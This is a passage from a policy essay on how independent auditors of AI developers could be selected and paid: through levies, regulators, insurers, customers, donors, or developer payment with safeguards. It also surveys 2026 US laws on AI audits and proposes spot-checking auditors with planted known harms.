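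The proposed levy is modeled on American financial auditing, in which public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). That money pays for supervising auditors, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting a levy but not for assigning auditors. The best evidence for assigning auditors is still the experiment in Gujarat, where assignment was part of a package that greatly reduced false reports.

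A fund could also be voluntary. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put each contribution at about $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would buy at least 16 of the cheapest audits described in the first section. But a developer that dislikes the reports can stop contributing.

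Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content, has a milder form of this problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the first six years. A member's contract cannot end early without the trustees' consent, so Meta can't dismiss a member who displeases it. However, the Board needs more money from Meta to continue, so its members have a collective reason to stay on good terms with the company.

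Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition meant to make IVOs develop better methods, because an auditor would gain nothing by doing better work. Competitive bidding partly answers this objection, especially if inspections of an IVO's past audits affect its chances of winning new ones. But bidding gives the administrator discretion, and lobbying an official is easier than influencing a random draw. The administrator could combine the two methods by drawing at random among qualified bidders, with higher odds for those with better inspection records.

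Assignment might also send an auditor who doesn't understand the system. Suppose a developer would choose a specialist who recognises 80% of the harms in the material and reports 60% of those, while a random draw produces a generalist who recognises 50% and reports 95% of those. Each would report about 48% of the harms, so assigning the auditor at random would not increase the share reported. An assigned auditor who recognised 70% and also reported 95% of those would report about 67% of all the harms. Kalkar and colleagues would qualify IVOs only for particular kinds of work, so an organisation qualified to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess hacking abilities. Where no single IVO knew enough, several could work together under one that remained accountable.

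### Payment by a regulator

A regulator could select and pay auditors directly, or do the work with its own staff, and could fund either with industry fees instead of taxes. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their products since 1992, but they cannot choose or dismiss the reviewers. A regulator could also choose the auditor and have the developer pay. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, and the firm pays even if the authority appoints the expert.

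Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the FDA reviews the results. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, similarly separates generating facts about an AI system from analysing the evidence, and he expects developers to supply most of the facts relevant to the system's risk. A publicly paid reviewer who only analyses a developer's test results may notice problems the developer overlooked, but will miss harms the developer never tested for unless the regulator can order new tests.

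Public bodies may also lack expertise. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) raises this objection to schemes in which a government licenses IVOs and revokes the licences of those that are too lenient. To spot leniency, the government would need people able to question technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. Weil argues that if it had such people, it would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

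The objection is weaker if supervisors only have to test the auditors. An official who could not find a fault unaided can still plant a known one in a sample and check whether the auditor's report mentions it. Supervisors would still need experts for disputes over ambiguous findings, but far fewer than they would need to audit every developer.

Political influence is harder to deal with. A government may not want an embarrassing finding about a developer whose models it uses for defence or that it regards as a national champion, and it may be eager for one about a developer with which it is in dispute. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government could supervise IVOs if officials need protection from political change, funding restrictions or salary caps. They cite ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. A private supervisor would still need legal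 power to make a developer hand over confidential records.

### Payment by insurers

Weil proposes a legal requirement that AI developers carry insurance against liability for harm to others. The insurer would assess the developer's systems or hire specialists to do it. An insurer that overlooked a serious risk and set the premium too low would have to pay the resulting claims, while one that exaggerated the risk would lose the customer to a cheaper rival. The developer could still choose and change its insurer, but a more lenient insurer would risk its own money.

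Insurers already fund safety assessments in other industries. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment, and American car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicles for safety. Weil argues that insurers could price AI policies from what they can observe beforehand, such as a model's abilities, how widely the developer deploys it and how it performs in safety tests. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear, which would give developers a reason to open their systems to testing. A major change, such as training a much stronger model, would trigger a new assessment.

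This gives an auditor a strong reason to recognise harms that would lead to claims, but not other harms. Suppose an insurer has agreed to pay up to $1 billion. One flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $50 billion. The expected damage from each is $5 million a year. The insurer would expect to pay all of that for the first flaw but only $100,000 a year for the second, because its payout is capped at $1 billion. It would therefore be willing to spend 50 times as much to find and remove the first flaw as the second.

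Weil accepts that insurance would not make anyone price the most extreme risks properly. He proposes public oversight of those risks and requiring insurers to disclose their assessments, with liability for false ones. Developers could also share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Weil adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment of AI agents, also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for the Hugging Face attack, but less so for dangers that don't also occur in smaller forms that lead to insurance claims.

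Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would carefully assess even ordinary risks. In 2012, American officials hoped that insurance against hacking would spread good security practices. Most insurers instead relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. A company could truthfully answer that it used a second login check even if some old accounts lacked one. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, because data on past losses is scarce and quickly outdated, and insurers competing for a growing market will avoid expensive assessments.

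The comparison may be too pessimistic for the largest AI developers. A thorough inspection isn't worth its cost to an insurer when a small firm pays $5,000 a year for its policy. But if $1 billion of cover cost 2% a year, the premium would be $20 million, and a $1 million audit would take 5% of it. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is stronger for the thousands of smaller companies that build products on these developers' models. One faulty model could also lead many of those companies to file claims at once, which gives insurers a reason to exclude such losses or limit how much cover they sell.

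Many insurers are already withdrawing cover for AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. A law requiring developers to buy cover will not work if no insurer will sell it.

Insurers can also have reasons not to look for weaknesses. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, written by someone who used to work in cyber insurance, recounts that an insurer that found a weakness in a client's network and did nothing could face a legal claim, so it was "Better not to know". Clients were also reluctant to share internal data that the insurer might use to contest an insurance claim. A developer might withhold evidence from its insurer for the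 same reason.

Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If the law doesn't make a developer pay for a harm, its insurer loses nothing by missing it. Insurers therefore have little reason to look for harms that are hard to prove in court or too small for each victim to sue over, such as slightly worse advice for one group of users. According to a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, insurers have considerable room to reduce harm, but many conditions would have to be met, as Schwarcz and Wolff also argue.

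Some supporters of verification expect it to develop before insurance. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would make an insurance market possible. Insurers could then use audits arranged by others, but they would be relying on the auditors before having paid any claims that resulted from those auditors' mistakes.

### Payment by customers and donors

Companies that buy AI systems could commission the audits. They know how they use a system, and they can replace an auditor who misses problems that affect them. But each company has a reason to let others pay. If an audit costs $1 million and 1,000 companies would each gain $5,000 from it, they would gain $5 million in total, but no company would pay for the audit alone.

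Customers can jointly fund audits so that the audited company doesn't pay its auditor. Under the International Accord, clothing brands that buy from garment factories pay fees on a sliding scale into a joint workplace safety programme. Because the factories don't pay these fees, they can't use them to reward lenient inspectors. However, brands join voluntarily, and a brand that wants cheap clothes quickly may prefer not to learn about safety problems such as a locked emergency exit.

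Customers also cannot open the developer's records to an auditor. Kalkar and colleagues recount a case in which Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company to extract data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data, which hindered later audits. An auditor paid by customers could have the same difficulty getting a developer's training data. And customers have little reason to pay an auditor to look for harms to other people.

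An evaluator funded by donations can choose its own subject, and the developer has no fee to withdraw. Donors are also more likely to pay for work on harms to people who buy nothing from the developer. But Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support enough assessments. The evaluator also depends on its donors, who may lose interest in a subject.

Donor-funded evaluators depend on developers to different degrees, according to the work they do. Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome to Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence. The same loss could threaten the existence of an organisation that specialises in testing unreleased models. Donations therefore protect an evaluator best when it can do useful work on public products or published evidence.

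Shared opinions are a subtler source of bias. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found close social ties between evaluators and developers' staff, who often think alike about AI risk. An evaluator paid entirely by donors can still overlook a kind of harm that nobody in this circle takes seriously. Hiring people from affected professions and communities would reduce this bias more than changing who pays.

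### Developer payment with safeguards

Most proposals for IVOs let developers choose and pay their auditor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that opt in. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Scholl's objection that IVOs would compete on speed and cost applies to this scheme. Weil thinks the legal protection makes the problem worse, because a protected developer has less reason to reduce risks beyond what its certificate requires.

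If developers continue to pay their auditors, rules on the relationship can remove some of the pressure to report favourably. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations that covers access and independence. It bars people from evaluating a developer if they or their close family directly own shares in it. This removes the personal gain from a favourable report, but the evaluator's employer still has an interest in winning another contract. Outsiders also cannot easily verify that an evaluator meets such conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to examine evaluation projects, but had to judge access and independence from visible signs because the contracts were secret. Publishing the contract terms would solve this with little downside.

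An auditor has less to lose by upsetting a client if it cannot also sell that client other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars American auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. A small auditor with one large client would still depend on that client, so it could help to also cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one developer.

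An auditor's staff may favor a developer because they hope to work there. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators who used to work for a developer often still own shares that they can't yet sell. A cooling-off period, which bans people from moving between developer and auditor for a year or more, weakens both incentives. It also shrinks a small pool of experts, many of whom learned their skills at the companies they would audit.

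Koivula and Tlaie want auditors to rotate after a set period, as the auditors of listed companies must in Britain. The length of the period matters less than whether the developer can dismiss or reappoint the auditor. If the developer can decline to renew the contract each year for up to five years, the auditor has a reason to be lenient in the first four. Requiring a single five-year term, with no early dismissal or reappointment, would leave the auditor with no renewal to protect. In Gujarat, a three-year limit alone did not prevent false reports.

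Publication rights protect findings that an honest auditor wants to report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators publish a review of a developer's risk report. The review would state whether they disagreed with the report's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would generally be free to publish anything else except confidential information, including concerns about the developer's behavior during the review. Anthropic later wanted approval over reports by new firms, which is more restrictive.

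Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the body that supervises IVOs and giving the public a statement of the scope, result and limitations. The public statement could then omit a harm that depended on a trade secret, but the supervisor would still see it in the full report. The public would still have to trust the supervisor to act on it.

None of these rules gives the auditor access to the developer's records. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict access after the evaluator finds something worrying. They also warn against letting the developer control the evaluator's notes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a developer that objects to a request should have to offer an alternative, and that an arbitrator should make a binding decision.

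The auditor must also decide what to conclude if evidence is still missing. If it makes its best guess, a developer gains by withholding damaging evidence, but if it assumes the worst, the result may be wrong. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. Kalkar and colleagues suggest reporting "insufficient evidence" as a separate result. That avoids a false accusation, but it discourages secrecy only if customers and regulators don't treat such a result as a pass.

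### The rules so far

California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms the signature. Weil had written in July 2026 that the bill had failed, and he described a version that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. The enacted law contains no such protection. A court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case.

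SB 813 explicitly allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. It does not require developers to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors who check compliance with California's AI rules to register with the state from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

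| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must have an audit | Choice and payment of the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent"; no licensing body named |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026; criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 | Nobody | The assessed company may pay, but not according to the result |
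| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | Auditors may not have interests likely to impair their independence |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 as a pilot | Nobody | The state approves up to five IVOs; companies would typically choose and pay one |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Developers would hire an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce |
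| EU Code of Practice | In effect for developers that sign it | Signatories, in specified situations | The developer appoints the evaluator |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments signed in September 2026 | Six companies that agreed to it | Each company hires its own auditor |

None of these arrangements has a public body or common fund assign an auditor to a developer. Illinois has the strictest wording on money, but its effect will depend on how "financially independent" is interpreted. If the term only forbids owning shares in the developer, an auditor could still earn most of its income from one client. If it forbids relying on a developer's fees, few small evaluators could qualify without other funding.

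The White House Accord will take effect first. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check, and they could favour those likely to interpret the standards generously. Kalkar and colleagues see the Accord as an endorsement of self-regulation that could devalue independent verification.

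Legal protection for auditors also affects their incentives. An earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have made IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would protect honest auditors from lawsuits by angry developers, but it would also remove the threat of damages for careless work. A law could instead protect auditors who followed their published plan and kept full records, and leave other auditors liable.

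Compulsory audits can also exclude some harms by design. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act concern catastrophic risks and focus mainly on models, so an auditor could follow either one fully without examining whether an employer's hiring tool rejects older applicants. Kalkar and colleagues would make the duty to have an audit depend on how a system is used. The same model might need an audit by an IVO when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

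### Checking the auditors

Any of these arrangements would work better if somebody checked the auditors' work. Before an audit, accreditation tests whether an organisation has suitable staff, methods and rules on conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues note that nobody has yet established criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. They recommend practical tests like those that forensic laboratories take, with some hidden among routine cases so that evaluators cannot make a special effort. A skilled auditor may still soften a finding, so accreditation does more to ensure that auditors can recognise problems than that they report them.

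Kalkar and colleagues propose an inspection body that would review some finished audits chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences and some that had drawn credible complaints. It could accept an audit, demand corrections or declare it materially deficient. The IVO would pay to redo unsupported work. After serious or repeated failures, it would receive no new assignments and could lose its licence. The random selection is essential for measuring how common bad audits are, because complaints mostly concern harms that are already known.

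Inspectors would learn most from the auditor's working notes. If a harm appears in the notes but not in the report, the auditor recognised it and failed to report it. If a harm in the material examined appears in neither, the auditor probably failed to recognise it. Auditors could keep incriminating thoughts out of their notes, so it would help to require them to record a first verdict before the developer comments. SB 813 requires California to consider inadequate documentation as a reason for suspending an IVO. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing and lets members of the public report misconduct to the state.

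For AI, the inspection body could adapt Gujarat's backchecks by secretly planting known harms in the material. Suppose it plants 30 and expects a competent, honest auditor to report 80% of them. If it investigates every auditor who misses 12 or more, it will wrongly investigate a competent, honest auditor about 1% of the time and catch one who reports only half the harms about 90% of the time. These rates assume that an auditor's misses are independent. The inspection body could spread the 30 harms over several audits. The developer must not know which harms are planted, or it could warn the auditor.

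Planted cases cover only harms that somebody has thought of, so a second auditor should also repeat part of the real work. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside money in the common fund for this, and neither developers nor the first auditor could veto its use. Choosing the second auditor is difficult because few organisations are qualified. A rival might exaggerate mistakes to win future work, while auditors who take turns checking each other might agree to be lenient. Universities that don't bid for audits would have less reason to do either, as long as they don't depend on the same developers for research funding.

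A backcheck that uses the same incomplete records as the first audit will miss the same harms. The inspection body therefore also needs the legal power to compare the developer's list of cases with an independent source.

| Arrangement | Who selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor | Misses it can reduce | Misses it can leave or create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pool | Administrator selects, pays from a levy and can dismiss | Findings softened to win repeat business; cases skipped because the fee is too low | Harms in withheld records; harms the assigned auditor lacks the skill to recognise |
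| Voluntary pool | Fund selects, pays and can dismiss, but developers can stop contributing | Findings softened to please a particular client | Findings that might make major contributors leave |
| Regulator | Regulator selects and can dismiss; taxes or fees pay | Findings softened to please the developer; harms in records that the law can open | Politically unwelcome findings; harms that officials don't understand |
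| Compulsory insurance | Insurer selects, pays and can dismiss; developer chooses the insurer | Harms likely to cause insured losses | Catastrophes beyond the cover; harms without liability; findings the insurer keeps private |
| Customers | Customers select, pay and can dismiss | Harms to customers in real use | Harms to other people; harms visible only in the developer's records |
| Donors | Evaluator usually selects its own subject; donors can end funding | Harms that no client would pay to find | Findings that could cost the evaluator its access; subjects that donors neglect |
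| Developer, with safeguards | Developer selects and pays; contract or law limits dismissal | Findings softened for a result-based fee, consulting work or a job; findings the developer would otherwise censor | Ambiguous findings softened to win the next contract |
| Inspection and backchecks, added to any of the above | Inspection body selects the second examiner | Harms the first auditor failed to recognise or report | Harms outside the records that both auditors receive |
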